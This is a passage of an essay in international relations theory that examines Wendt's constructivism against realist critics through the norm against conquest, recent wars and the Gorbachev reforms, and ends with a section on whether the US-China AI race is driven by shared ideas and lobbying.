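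If American interests alone had made conquest rare, Washington's friends should escape punishment for it, and conquest should be more common in regions Washington cares little about. The first prediction has some support. The United States supplied arms to Indonesia while it occupied East Timor, and in 2019 recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights. The second fits Africa less well. African governments agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they had inherited from colonial rule, and those borders have mostly lasted. Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in February 2022 that African states had kept these borders "not because our borders satisfied us", but because they wanted peace more than better borders.

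Fazal treats self-interest as one of the reasons states follow the norm. She says that some states honour it because they have no territorial ambitions, others because they value stability or fear punishment, and others because they can no longer imagine violating it. Only the last group has internalized the norm as legitimate in Wendt's sense. The evidence supports Wendt's claim that a norm about sovereignty affects what states do with a defeated country, but it does not show that most governments follow the norm because they think it is right.

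### Replacing governments instead of annexing land

The Soviet Union's invasion of Hungary in 1956 was typical of how powerful states dominated weaker ones after the Second World War. Soviet forces installed a government that would stay in the Warsaw Pact, but the Soviet Union claimed no Hungarian land. Fazal argues that the norm against conquest encouraged this kind of intervention, since a state that could not annex a troublesome neighbour could still change its government.

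Powerful states have also benefited from the distinction between annexation and other kinds of intervention. Goettlich notes that international law protects states against many kinds of outside intervention and does not clearly support treating annexation as worse than invasion or regime change. Treating annexation as a separate and graver offence helped the United States, which promised to leave Iraq's borders alone, to present its 2003 invasion as legitimate.

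For Wendt, a state survives even when its government is replaced. But if a strong state removes governments whose policies it dislikes, those policies can disappear even though every state survives, so the low death rate of states makes his case against selection look stronger than it is. This selection pressure falls on governments instead of states, and what it favours depends on the intervening power. Moscow wanted obedience from Hungary, while Waltz would expect competition to favour states able to look after themselves.

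Secure borders have changed domestic politics as well. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's finding that when borders are fixed, the leaders of weak states don't have to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army against his neighbours. Under Waltz's theory, a state governed like this should have lost out to a better-run one. Zaire's survival is good evidence that competition between states had become much weaker, which was not always good for the people who lived in them.

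The norm may also have prolonged some civil wars. Fazal draws on the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who argues that states unable to take a weak neighbour's territory intervened in its civil wars instead. South Africa did this in Angola in the 1980s.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 came closer to breaking the Lockean rule than any event since Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In 2008 Vladimir Putin had described Ukraine as "not even a state", and days before the invasion he said Russia had created it. His forces tried to take Kyiv. By denying Ukraine's right to exist as a free state, Putin treated it as an enemy in Wendt's sense.

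Early in Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, Fazal distinguished three possible Russian aims. Installing a puppet government would violate Ukraine's sovereignty without directly challenging the norm against conquest. Annexing Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk would weaken the norm, and absorbing the whole country would challenge it most seriously. Russia failed to take Kyiv. It had already annexed Crimea in 2014, and in September 2022 it declared the annexation of four more regions, which it only partly controlled.

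Ukraine has lost land but survived as a state, so the war's outcome resembles that of a violent Lockean conflict. Ukraine survived the first assault because its army fought and other governments supplied it with weapons, and Russian restraint had little to do with it. Force upheld the rule against eliminating a state, which in Wendt's terms is the shallowest of three degrees of internalization. Some of the governments that helped Ukraine feared for their own security, so their support does not by itself show that they valued the rule.

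Support for Ukraine has also weakened. In February 2023, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that demanded Russia's withdrawal. Two years later only 93 voted for a similar resolution, and the United States voted against it. In *Conquest Is Back*, Fazal (2025) argues that such reactions are the best measure of a norm's strength. She expects any transfer of Ukrainian land to make conquest seem more normal, but thinks it would do less harm if it stayed unofficial, as in Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia controls both regions, but most governments regard them as parts of Georgia.

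The American peace plan of November 2025 went further, proposing that the United States and others recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as de facto Russian, while its first point said that Ukraine's sovereignty would be confirmed. The plan would have rewarded the conquest of territory while upholding the state's right to exist. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, objected that forcing a lopsided agreement on Kyiv would undermine Ukraine's future sovereignty and the broader principle. A state forced to give up its defensible land may keep its seat at the United Nations but be easier to eliminate later.

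### Greenland, Venezuela and Iran

President Trump renewed his claim to Greenland in January 2026. He threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed it, and several of them sent small numbers of troops to the island. On 21 January he said at Davos that he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary-general. Greenland has about 57,000 people and few defenders, much like the places that Altman finds states now prefer to seize. Trump's threats, like his statements a year earlier, broke the rules of friendship but not the rule against eliminating states.

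The American intervention in Venezuela was much more violent. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president two days later, and the United States annexed no territory.

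The seizure of Venezuela's president gravely violated the country's sovereignty, but Venezuela continued to exist. The seizure could count as state death under Fazal's definition if Venezuela lost control of its foreign policy afterwards. Its government never formally gave up that control, but it may not have felt free to use it after a foreign army had removed its leader. The case fits the post-war pattern of changing who governs a country instead of annexing it. Venezuela had itself held a referendum in 2023 on taking a large part of neighbouring Guyana.

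The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. They had also bombed Iran during a twelve-day war in June 2025. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, but in March the Islamic Republic chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Neither attacker claimed Iranian territory, so the campaign targeted Iran's government and military power without seeking to abolish the state. The relationship between Iran and Israel is harder to classify. Iran's leaders have long denied Israel's right to exist, which makes the two countries enemies in Wendt's sense, even though neither has tried to annex the other.

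Of these cases, only the invasion of Ukraine challenged a recognised state's right to exist, and it failed to eliminate Ukraine. The others show how much violence a Lockean rule permits. They also fit Rendall's view that leading powers are often more aggressive than their security requires, because neither Denmark nor Venezuela threatened the survival of the United States.

### Could small conquests bring back large ones?

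Fazal thinks small conquests may damage the norm more than large ones, because they provoke less resistance. She argues that the weak response to Russia's seizure of Crimea may have prepared the way for the 2022 invasion. If Russia had attacked only the Donbas region that year, it might have ended up with much the same territory and met less opposition. If the norm erodes, she expects places without broad recognition, such as Taiwan and Western Sahara, to be exposed first, and perhaps buffer states such as Mongolia later.

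Altman's findings give some reason to doubt this. States have continued to seize small areas since 1945, yet the conquest of whole states stayed rare for most of that time. If each small seizure weakened the rule against eliminating states, eight decades of seizures should have weakened it more. Crimea may be an exception, since Russia went on to attack the rest of Ukraine.

Fazal herself thinks the norm still has some force, because governments that violate it make excuses. Putin denied that Ukraine was a real state, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, denies any involvement in the M23 rebels' territorial advances in Congo. Such excuses show that a government expects others to care about the norm, but they are weak evidence that the government itself cares.

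The norm might also survive in a different form. Fazal suggests that China could first take Taiwan and secure its claims at sea, and then enforce limits on conquest to protect its own interests. Goettlich likewise expects states to change how they apply territorial integrity before they abandon it. In his account, nineteenth-century empires kept a strict rule against taking one another's colonies but destroyed states that they refused to recognise. A similar rule today might protect the great powers and their clients but leave a country like Taiwan exposed.

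## Can restraint begin and last when any state may turn aggressor?

A rule against conquest gives weak states little safety if their neighbours follow it only while it suits them. In his 1999 book, Wendt asked how states could come to restrain themselves more reliably. He asked how rivals, who already accept one another's right to exist, might become friends. He started there because he thought most states were already rivals. As Suganami observes, Wendt gives no matching account of how enemies become rivals, although aggressors do the most harm among enemies.

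### Four causes of change

Wendt had already argued that states that cooperate long enough come to see themselves as partners. He now proposes three causes that could lead one rival to start helping another, even for selfish reasons, and a fourth that makes helping safe enough.

States are interdependent when the outcome for each depends on what the other chooses. This is true even of enemies in an arms race, and it gives both sides something to gain from cooperating. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could learn only from each other's moves, but government ministers can describe a situation as a shared problem before either state acts. Wendt expects the largest effects where two states deal with each other most intensively, as France and Germany do, and he thinks other states may copy them.

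States share a common fate when an outside danger threatens them as a group, whether or not they have much to do with one another. Someone usually has to point this out, as the Shawnee leader Tecumseh did in the early nineteenth century when he travelled widely to persuade Native American nations that white settlement threatened them all. Many still declined to join him. A common danger may also produce only an alliance. France and Russia joined forces against Germany in the 1890s, but in Wendt's view both remained as self-interested as before.

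Growing similarity can help because states with similar institutions have fewer disputes and more easily see one another as members of the same group. Wendt admits that the evidence is mixed. European monarchies resembled one another but fought for centuries, and Arab states have shown little unity despite a common language. Similar states may have less to offer each other, and they sometimes exaggerate small differences to preserve a separate identity.

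All three causes make cooperation more attractive, but a state that relies on another also gives that state more ways to harm it. Wendt therefore treats self-restraint as necessary. He thinks any one of the three causes can be enough if states believe their partners will not exploit them, but self-restraint alone may lead only to indifference.

States can learn about one another's restraint by watching whether a neighbour follows the rules, though this takes many years. They can also look at how it settles disputes at home, which Wendt thinks is partly why democracies reassure one another. A state can also show restraint by binding itself, giving up something valuable without demanding an equal concession. One of Wendt's examples is Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders but seized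 Crimea twenty years later. Giving up the weapons had shown that Ukraine was no threat to Russia, but it could not make Russia restrain itself.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Wendt's main example of deliberate change is the foreign policy of Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991. In 1992, Wendt divided the process into four stages. The process began when Soviet leaders lost confidence in Lenin's theory that capitalist and socialist states were bound to conflict. The economy could not keep up with the West, the government was losing legitimacy at home, and Western governments had given assurances that they did not intend to invade.

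Gorbachev and his advisers then re-examined the relationship and concluded that Soviet behaviour had helped sustain the hostility. In the third stage they tried to remove the West's reasons for fear. Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan two months later. The final stage depended on the West's response, and Wendt expected such a policy to "wither on the vine" if nobody reciprocated.

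All four causes played some part. Gorbachev spoke of nuclear war as a danger to both sides, and he wanted Western trade and credit. Contested elections in 1989 made the Soviet Union somewhat more like its rivals. His restraint was most convincing later that year, when he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and so gave up a buffer zone Moscow had held for more than forty years.

The Western response was uneven, but one unrewarded concession did not end Gorbachev's policy. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. But by the end of that year the two countries had agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States.

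This pattern resembles GRIT, a strategy the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962. A state announces small concessions, carries them out without waiting for a bargain, and invites the other side to respond, while keeping enough weapons to stay safe. In *Reply*, Alan Collins defends his study of Gorbachev's use of GRIT and argues that such strategies help states build security communities.

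The political scientist William Wohlforth attributes Gorbachev's policy to the Soviet Union's decline in power relative to the United States. He argues that standard realist theories predict that a declining state will appease the stronger side. Soviet leaders were already reluctant to accept the consequences of using force during the Polish crisis of 1980 and 1981, several years before Gorbachev took office, which is good evidence that the change did not start with his ideas.

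Wendt accepts that Soviet nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but he thinks another leader might have responded to decline more aggressively. Realists draw different conclusions from decline. *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (Copeland, 2000), a review of Wendt's book, argues that a state must worry about any loss of power because its rival might turn aggressive after gaining superiority. That worry can be a reason to fight early. Austria-Hungary was declining when it chose war with Serbia in 1914.

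Decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but not why they trusted the West enough to give up Eastern Europe. Nuclear weapons could account for some of that confidence, since no one was likely to invade a country with thousands of them. The case is therefore consistent with Wendt's account but does not confirm it. Suganami describes the four causes as hypothetical sketches that Wendt did not design to explain any particular transition.

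### Western Europe after 1945

Western European governments created interdependence on purpose. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Both countries needed these materials to make weapons, and he said the plan would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six states signed a treaty the following year. They also faced a common danger from the Soviet Union, and West Germany and Italy had become democracies like the other four.

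Fear of exploitation nearly stopped the process. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a European army that would have included German soldiers. Within weeks West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and France then accepted German rearmament within NATO. This sequence fits Wendt's claim that the other causes achieve little without self-restraint.

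But West Germany had lost a war and had American, British and French troops on its soil, so outsiders could enforce much of this restraint. Wendt accepts that outside constraints can help begin the change, but he argues that they cannot complete it, because each state will still wonder what the others would do if the constraints disappeared.

German unification in 1990 removed some of them. Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand worried privately about a larger Germany, which shows that the old fear had survived four decades of cooperation. Germany again bound itself, agreeing to limit its armed forces to 370,000 and repeating its promise about weapons. France cut its military spending during the 1990s and abolished conscription soon afterwards, which would have been strange if it still saw Germany as a likely enemy. American troops stayed in smaller numbers, so the test was incomplete.

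### One aggressor among many

Wendt stated the most obvious objection to his theory himself. "One predator will best a hundred pacifists", he wrote, because nobody under anarchy guarantees their safety. Wendt thinks the argument is powerful because it assumes so little. Even if only one state wants conquest, for whatever reason, the rest must arm or suffer for it.

Wendt agrees that a peaceful state has no choice if the only other state is an aggressor. When there are many states, he argues that the outcome depends on how they regarded one another before the aggressor appeared. States that had only just met would defend themselves separately, then perhaps together once they recognised a common threat. States that were already enemies would struggle to form an alliance and would probably fall out after winning. States that had come to identify with one another would defend the victim even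 if the aggressor did not threaten them.

An aggressor can therefore force other states to defend themselves without making them distrust one another. NATO members armed against the Soviet Union for forty years, but most did not arm against their allies or treat one another's gains as threats. Greece and Turkey were the main exception.

Restraint still depends on material strength. Wendt grants that if the aggressor can withstand the whole group, the group is in the same position as a peaceful state facing a single enemy, and balance-of-power politics returns. A friendly group also has to be well armed, so restraint among its members cannot mean general disarmament.

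Sharing the cost of defence is another difficulty. Wendt acknowledges that an unselfish group may do better than a selfish one, but that a selfish member does best inside an unselfish group. In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, only three of NATO's 28 members met the alliance's guideline of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. Most of the others relied on American protection. Wendt thinks contributing is less risky when states are confident of one another's restraint, but they are still tempted to let others pay.

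The right response also depends on why the aggressor became aggressive. Wendt argues that if the cause is its domestic politics or human nature, friendly treatment will not change it, and other states will have to compete until it loses or changes from within. If earlier mistreatment made it aggressive, reassurance might help. He suggests that Nazi Germany became aggressive partly because of such mistreatment.

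Germany also shows how dangerous it can be to misjudge a state's aims. Many people in Britain thought the peace settlement of 1919 had treated Germany unfairly, and this made it easier for Britain and France to let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938. He occupied Prague less than six months later. Concessions that might satisfy an aggrieved state can strengthen one that is set on conquest, and Wendt offers no reliable way to tell the two kinds of state apart in time.

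### How expectations can deter or invite an attack

An invented example shows what a shared expectation adds to military strength. Suppose an aggressor gains 10 if it attacks a weak neighbour unopposed and loses 30 if a coalition comes to the neighbour's defence. If *q* is the chance that a coalition forms, the attack is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q* on average, or 10 − 40*q*. The aggressor gains on average only when *q* is below 25 per cent.

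The loss of 30 is material, since it consists of destroyed tanks, dead soldiers and lost revenue. Other states could not inflict it without an army, however friendly they felt toward one another. But a potential aggressor that expects this loss and stays at home never suffers it. Its belief about what other states would do keeps the peace from day to day, and those states need similar beliefs about one another to be willing to act together.

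If the aggressor puts the chance of a coalition at 30 per cent, it expects to lose 2 by attacking. If it lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, it expects to gain 2. A speech, an election or a failure to defend some other victim could change the estimate, even if no one builds or scraps a weapon.

Small doubts can add up when a coalition needs several members. Suppose it needs three, and the aggressor thinks each has a 65 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that all three join is then about 27 per cent, and the attack isn't worthwhile. If each member's chance falls to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 22 per cent, and the attack becomes worthwhile.

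The coalition's power also matters in the example. If it could inflict a loss of only 10, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a coalition was below 50 per cent. With a loss of 90, any chance above 10 per cent would deter the attack. Well-armed friends can therefore be less sure of one another than weakly armed ones and still deter an attack.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait shows how expectations can fail. On 25 July 1990 the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that her government had "no opinion" on disputes between Arab states, including Iraq's with Kuwait. He invaded eight days later, and then lost to a coalition he had probably not expected. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later denied that Iraq had taken the conversation as permission, so Glaspie's words may have had little effect. The coalition's strength could not deter Saddam if he did not expect it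 to oppose him.

Wendt regarded the Gulf War as an example of collective security among states that trusted one another. But many members of the coalition also cared about oil, and Saudi Arabia feared for its own territory, so a coalition would have been likely even without any wider sense of community. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that expectations about other states can decide whether an attack happens, whatever those expectations are based on.

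### Is the restraint genuine?

Copeland argues that even the warmest relations leave states uncertain about one another's intentions. Governments struggle to read each other's present aims, and they know even less about what another country will want in twenty years. In the version of his essay that Stefano Guzzini and Anna Leander reprinted in the collection *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), he writes that cooperation may be "just a façade masking aggressive desires".

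Copeland also uses Wendt's choice to leave most domestic politics aside as an argument against him. A country can change its aims because of an election, a coup or an economic collapse that its neighbours did nothing to cause. If diplomacy has little influence on such changes, he argues, a prudent leader has to consider what the other country could do with its power if it later became aggressive. Two states that both want only security can then end up fighting.

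Wendt answers that governments infer one another's intentions correctly much of the time, and that acts requiring sacrifice help them do so. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks its neighbour is as likely to be aggressive as peaceful. If 90 per cent of peaceful governments would make a friendly speech, and 80 per cent of aggressive ones would too, hearing the speech raises the chance that the neighbour is peaceful only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the neighbour instead withdraws from valuable territory, which 60 per cent of peaceful governments would do but only 5 per cent of aggressive ones, the chance rises to about 92 per cent.

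A convincing gesture guards against deception better than against later changes of mind. If a peaceful government has a 2 per cent chance each year of giving way to an aggressive one, the chance that the neighbour stays peaceful for the next twenty years is only about 67 per cent. Copeland's point about the future therefore holds even after a very convincing gesture.

Some commitments last longer than the government that makes them. A new Soviet leader could have disavowed Gorbachev's speeches at once, but could not quickly have rebuilt the missiles he destroyed or regained control of Eastern Europe. Schuman's coal and steel plan was meant to bind later French and German governments. Such measures limit what a future aggressor could do in its first months and give its neighbours time to react.

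Leaders who are unsure how a peaceful neighbour will behave in the future also have to weigh the risk that arming against it will help an aggressive party win power there. Because of this risk, preparing for the worst is not always the better policy, though it is when the neighbour is strong and close.

Wendt asks why, if uncertainty has such effects, so many states live beside stronger neighbours without much fear. He doubts that a balance of power explains the peace between Norway and Sweden or between Nigeria and Benin. Nigeria has more than fifteen times as many people as Benin, and nobody can know what a Nigerian government will want in 2050, yet Benin does not base its foreign policy on the danger of a Nigerian invasion. Copeland's argument fits relations between great powers better, because the stakes are higher and a shift in power could be harder to reverse.

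Copeland objects that fear and self-interest, two of Wendt's three reasons why states keep a rule, are private motives, so states that comply for those reasons are not acting on anything they share. He considers the contest between the two theories still open, partly because Wendt's book offers little empirical evidence.

### Does favouring one's own group rule out friendship?

Mercer argues that groups favour their own members, which suggests that states may start out competitive even without an aggressor or a bad experience. Wendt accepts this but disputes how fixed the group's boundary is. Citizens of one country already identify with millions of strangers, many of whose ancestors fought one another. If people can extend their loyalty from a village to a nation, he sees no reason in principle why they could not extend part of it beyond the nation.

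A 1954 experiment in Oklahoma gives this some support. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The boys were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help. Hostility fell when they had to work together on problems that neither group could solve alone, such as restoring the camp's water supply. In Wendt's terms, the groups were then interdependent and shared a common fate.

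Twenty-two boys are a small sample, and the experimenters arranged both the quarrel and the reconciliation. They could also have stopped any serious fight, so the boys did not live under anarchy. States that cooperate on a shared problem have more to lose than the boys did if one of them cheats.

A wider identity may also move competition outward instead of ending it. If the French and the Germans come to favour fellow Europeans, the psychology Mercer draws on implies that they will discriminate more against people outside Europe. The result might be peace within a few large groups and rivalry between them. This would still refute the claim that anarchy makes every state compete with every other, but it gives little reason to expect friendship across the whole system.

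### Medieval lords and the language of community

Medieval Europe seems to offer a direct test of whether ideas of community produce restraint. In *Feudal Europe, 800–1300*, Fischer (1992) examined a claim he attributed to constructivists and other "critical theorists", that shared understandings and values bring corresponding practices with them. People then described Christendom as a single community whose members owed one another loyalty and justice. Fischer argued that lords nevertheless seized and fortified land, made alliances and settled disputes by force, much as modern states do.

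The Church repeatedly tried to limit the fighting. From 989, bishops in France gathered lords and knights at councils and had them swear to leave churches, clergy and peasants alone. Later councils banned combat from Wednesday evening to Monday morning. The bishops had to renew these oaths for decades, which suggests that many lords broke them.

Rodney Bruce Hall and Friedrich Kratochwil replied in 1993 that Fischer had misread the theorists he criticised and misused the history. Wendt added that Fischer had tested a prediction constructivists had not made, because shared ideas can organise conflict as well as cooperation.

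Medieval feuds illustrate his point. In parts of Germany, custom and law allowed a nobleman to pursue a feud for a legitimate grievance if he gave his opponent formal notice. Lords who fought this way followed shared rules about violence, even though they broke the rules bishops preached. Fischer may therefore have compared their behaviour with the wrong set of ideas.

But this defence fits any outcome if scholars may choose the relevant ideas after seeing what people did. They could attribute peace to the lords' belief in community and war to their belief in feuding. To explain behaviour by a culture, a constructivist needs independent evidence of that culture, such as which killings people condemned, what excuses offenders made, and whether lords punished those who attacked without notice.

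The dispute also leaves out causes that are neither anarchy nor ideas. Benno Teschke, in *Geopolitical Relations in the European Middle Ages* (1998), traces the constant fighting to property relations. Lords lived on what they took from peasants by force, so they competed for land and labour, which one lord could usually gain only if another lost them. If Teschke is right, the fighting does not prove Waltz right either, because an equally anarchic system in which landowners got rich by other means might have been much less violent.

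### Why does one set of ideas win?

In "The False Promise of International Institutions", which Wendt replied to in 1995, Mearsheimer asked why some ideas come to dominate while others fade. If constructivists cannot answer, they can describe a change from rivalry to friendship only after it has happened. Wendt agrees that Mearsheimer's question is the real one. He answers that a structure such as self-help exists because states keep acting on it, and that it changes when enough of them act differently.

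That leaves open why they act differently. The four causes, which Wendt set out four years later, give a fuller answer. According to this theory, ideas of friendship will spread where states depend on each other, face a common danger or resemble one another, provided that they trust one another's restraint. Lasting hostility after a rise in all four would count against the theory.

Wendt admits that he does not explain what strengthens or weakens the four causes. Domestic politics probably explains much of this. He also leaves open how a change in a few states spreads to the whole system. He writes that two states becoming friends among 200 rivals will not alter the culture, unless perhaps they are the only superpowers, in which case others may follow. This gives material power a large role in determining which ideas prevail, as a realist would expect.

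Mearsheimer's account has a similar gap. He wrote that some states are especially friendly "for historical or ideological reasons", which, as Wendt points out, doesn't explain the friendship. But Mearsheimer can treat such friendships as exceptions that matter little to his theory, while Wendt needs to explain them because they are the main evidence that anarchy can work differently.

### Does change run only towards friendship?

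In Wendt's 1999 book, progress is possible but not guaranteed. He expects states to slip back only after a severe shock from outside the culture, but the causes of progress he lists could in principle weaken as well as grow. For example, trade can shrink, a common enemy can disappear, and a democracy can become a dictatorship.

Ancient China seems to have moved from restraint to enmity without any such shock. According to the traditional history, Duke Xiang of Song refused in 638 BC to attack the army of Chu while it was crossing a river, because he thought it dishonourable. He lost the battle and died of his wounds the following year. In the same century the ruler of Qi helped to re-establish two small states that invaders had overrun. Restraint was already limited, since larger states were absorbing many smaller ones. By the third century BC even this limited restraint had largely gone,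 apparently because of competition among the states themselves.

Wendt went much further in "Why a World State is Inevitable" (2003), arguing that individuals and groups struggle for recognition as equals, and that those denied it will keep challenging the existing order, by force if necessary. Anarchy lets them fight, and military technology makes each round more destructive, so no arrangement that leaves some people unrecognised can be stable. He described a sequence from a bare system of states, through a society that accepts sovereignty and a world society that rejects war, to collective security and finally a world state with a monopoly of legitimate force. He guessed that this might take one or two centuries.

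Wendt's 2003 argument is hard to reconcile with his 1992 claim that there is no "logic" of anarchy apart from what states do, because it relies on a logic of anarchy to drive states towards a single destination. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that this left too little room for human choice, which constructivists had worked to restore. A chapter in Guzzini and Leander's *Constructivism and International Relations* criticises Wendt for neglecting diplomacy in his theory of history.

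Wendt replied that people can still speed up or delay the process, and that only its outcome is inevitable. That outcome is inevitable only if the pressure for recognition outlasts every attempt to suppress it. A dominant state might keep others subordinate for centuries, or a nuclear war might destroy the societies whose struggle was meant to produce the world state. Dissatisfied groups may also prefer a state of their own to equal membership in a larger one, as the number of new states since 1945 suggests.

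The case against Waltz does not depend on any of this. A world state would prove little about whether anarchy forces states to compete, because it would end anarchy.

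## How far do shared ideas drive the AI race between the United States and China?

The United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence, as Waltz would expect of the two strongest states when no government stands above them. A constructivist would ask how much of this competition comes from the race narrative, the idea that AI development is a contest that one state will win and the others will lose.

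Constructivists claim that calling AI development a race helps to create one. Suppose American officials believe that China is racing. They spend more on AI, stop sales of their best chips to China and put off safety rules. Chinese officials cannot see the motive behind these measures, so they take them as hostile and respond in kind. The Americans then have good evidence for a belief that had little basis when they formed it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race can create a security dilemma in this way.

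Talk of an AI race and an actual race can also each occur without the other, so Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both in *An AI race for strategic advantage*.

### Fiction, exaggeration or self-fulfilling belief?

Critics of the race narrative often mix three claims. The first is that the race is a fiction, because China is not trying to do what Americans fear. The second is that the competition is real, but Americans exaggerate China's strength or the winner's reward. The third is that the race is real now because both sides expected one. Arbel and Tokson come close to making all three in one article. Their title suggests that the race is a fiction, most of their argument concerns how little a winner would gain, and they warn that talk of a race could create one.

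To separate the claims, suppose each country would spend 100 on AI for its own reasons, and adds half of what it thinks the other spends.

If the race is a fiction, China ignores the United States and spends 100. Americans wrongly believe that China spends 200, so they spend 200 too. If they knew the true figure, they would spend 150.

If China reacts to American spending but Americans overestimate China's spending by 30, the United States settles at 220 and China at 210. Without the error, each would settle at 200.

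If expectations created the race, both countries react to each other and have accurate figures. Each spends 200, twice what it would spend if neither reacted.

| Version | US spends | China spends | If Americans had the right figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 200 | 100 | US 150, China 100 |
| Exaggeration | 220 | 210 | 200 each |
| Made by expectations | 200 | 200 | No change |

Better intelligence gathering would help a good deal if the race is a fiction, a little if Americans exaggerate it, and not at all if the two countries' expectations created it. How strongly each country reacts to the other can matter more than any error in what it believes about the other. If each added 90 per cent of the other's spending instead of half, even two perfectly informed countries would each spend 1,000.

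Waltz would say the United States and China react so strongly to each other's AI spending because of their power, since any state must watch an equally strong one. Wendt would say the strength of the reaction depends on what the two states have come to mean to each other, so the United States might not increase its own spending at all in response to British spending.

### Who calls it a race?

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The *New Yorker* later reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials the same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a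 sales pitch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

Companies soon used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes similar arguments in disputes over antitrust law and data privacy.

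Others used the narrative to ask for public money. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the method to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

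Much of this history comes from a paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In a separate essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research organisations that the article credits with influence on the Biden administration's chip policy.

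The lobbying record shows who gained from the narrative, but the narrative could still be true, and some of its promoters believed it. A better reason to doubt its power is that people have used it to support opposite policies. Officials under Biden wanted to reach AGI first and restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, agreed with him, while the AI company Anthropic argued for tighter controls. All of them wanted to beat China, so the narrative gave them a shared goal but did not determine which policies they supported.

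### What scholars found in the documents

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews major policy documents and 62 publications, all from 2024 or earlier, that use the phrase "AI cold war" about the United States and China. The publications were found by searching two academic databases for the phrase. The paper traces the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*.

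On one reading, the narrative of an AI cold war grows mainly out of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. Writers who accept the narrative point to military investment and to AI's many uses in both war and civilian life. Critics answer that Americans have overestimated rivals before. In the 1950s they feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and neither existed.

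A search for the phrase finds people who already think the comparison with the Cold War is worth discussing, so the review cannot show how common the narrative is or whether it changed any government's policy. But it does complicate the view that only Americans promote the contest. He and Heeks cite earlier work by Jinghan Zeng, who argued that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. If Zeng is right, Americans may have invented the race to superintelligence, but both governments have found it useful to describe AI as a matter of national security.

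Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), summarise an analysis of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They argue that in an arms race, states act as single units, care mainly about security, treat one side's gain as the other's loss and develop a weapon. The strategy papers fit this description poorly. All three governments mix security with economic aims and national status, and they treat AI mostly as a technology for the whole economy, although one Chinese document mentions weapons called "killer bees". They also rely on cross-border networks of firms and universities, though their strategies play this down.

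Schmid and colleagues propose the term "geopolitical innovation race", meaning competition for technological leadership that still leaves room for cooperation. This supports the exaggeration version more than the fiction version, since their alternative is still a race. The strategies they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Governments also write these strategies for the public, so they are unlikely to describe any AI weapons being developed in secret.

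### Is China racing to superintelligence?

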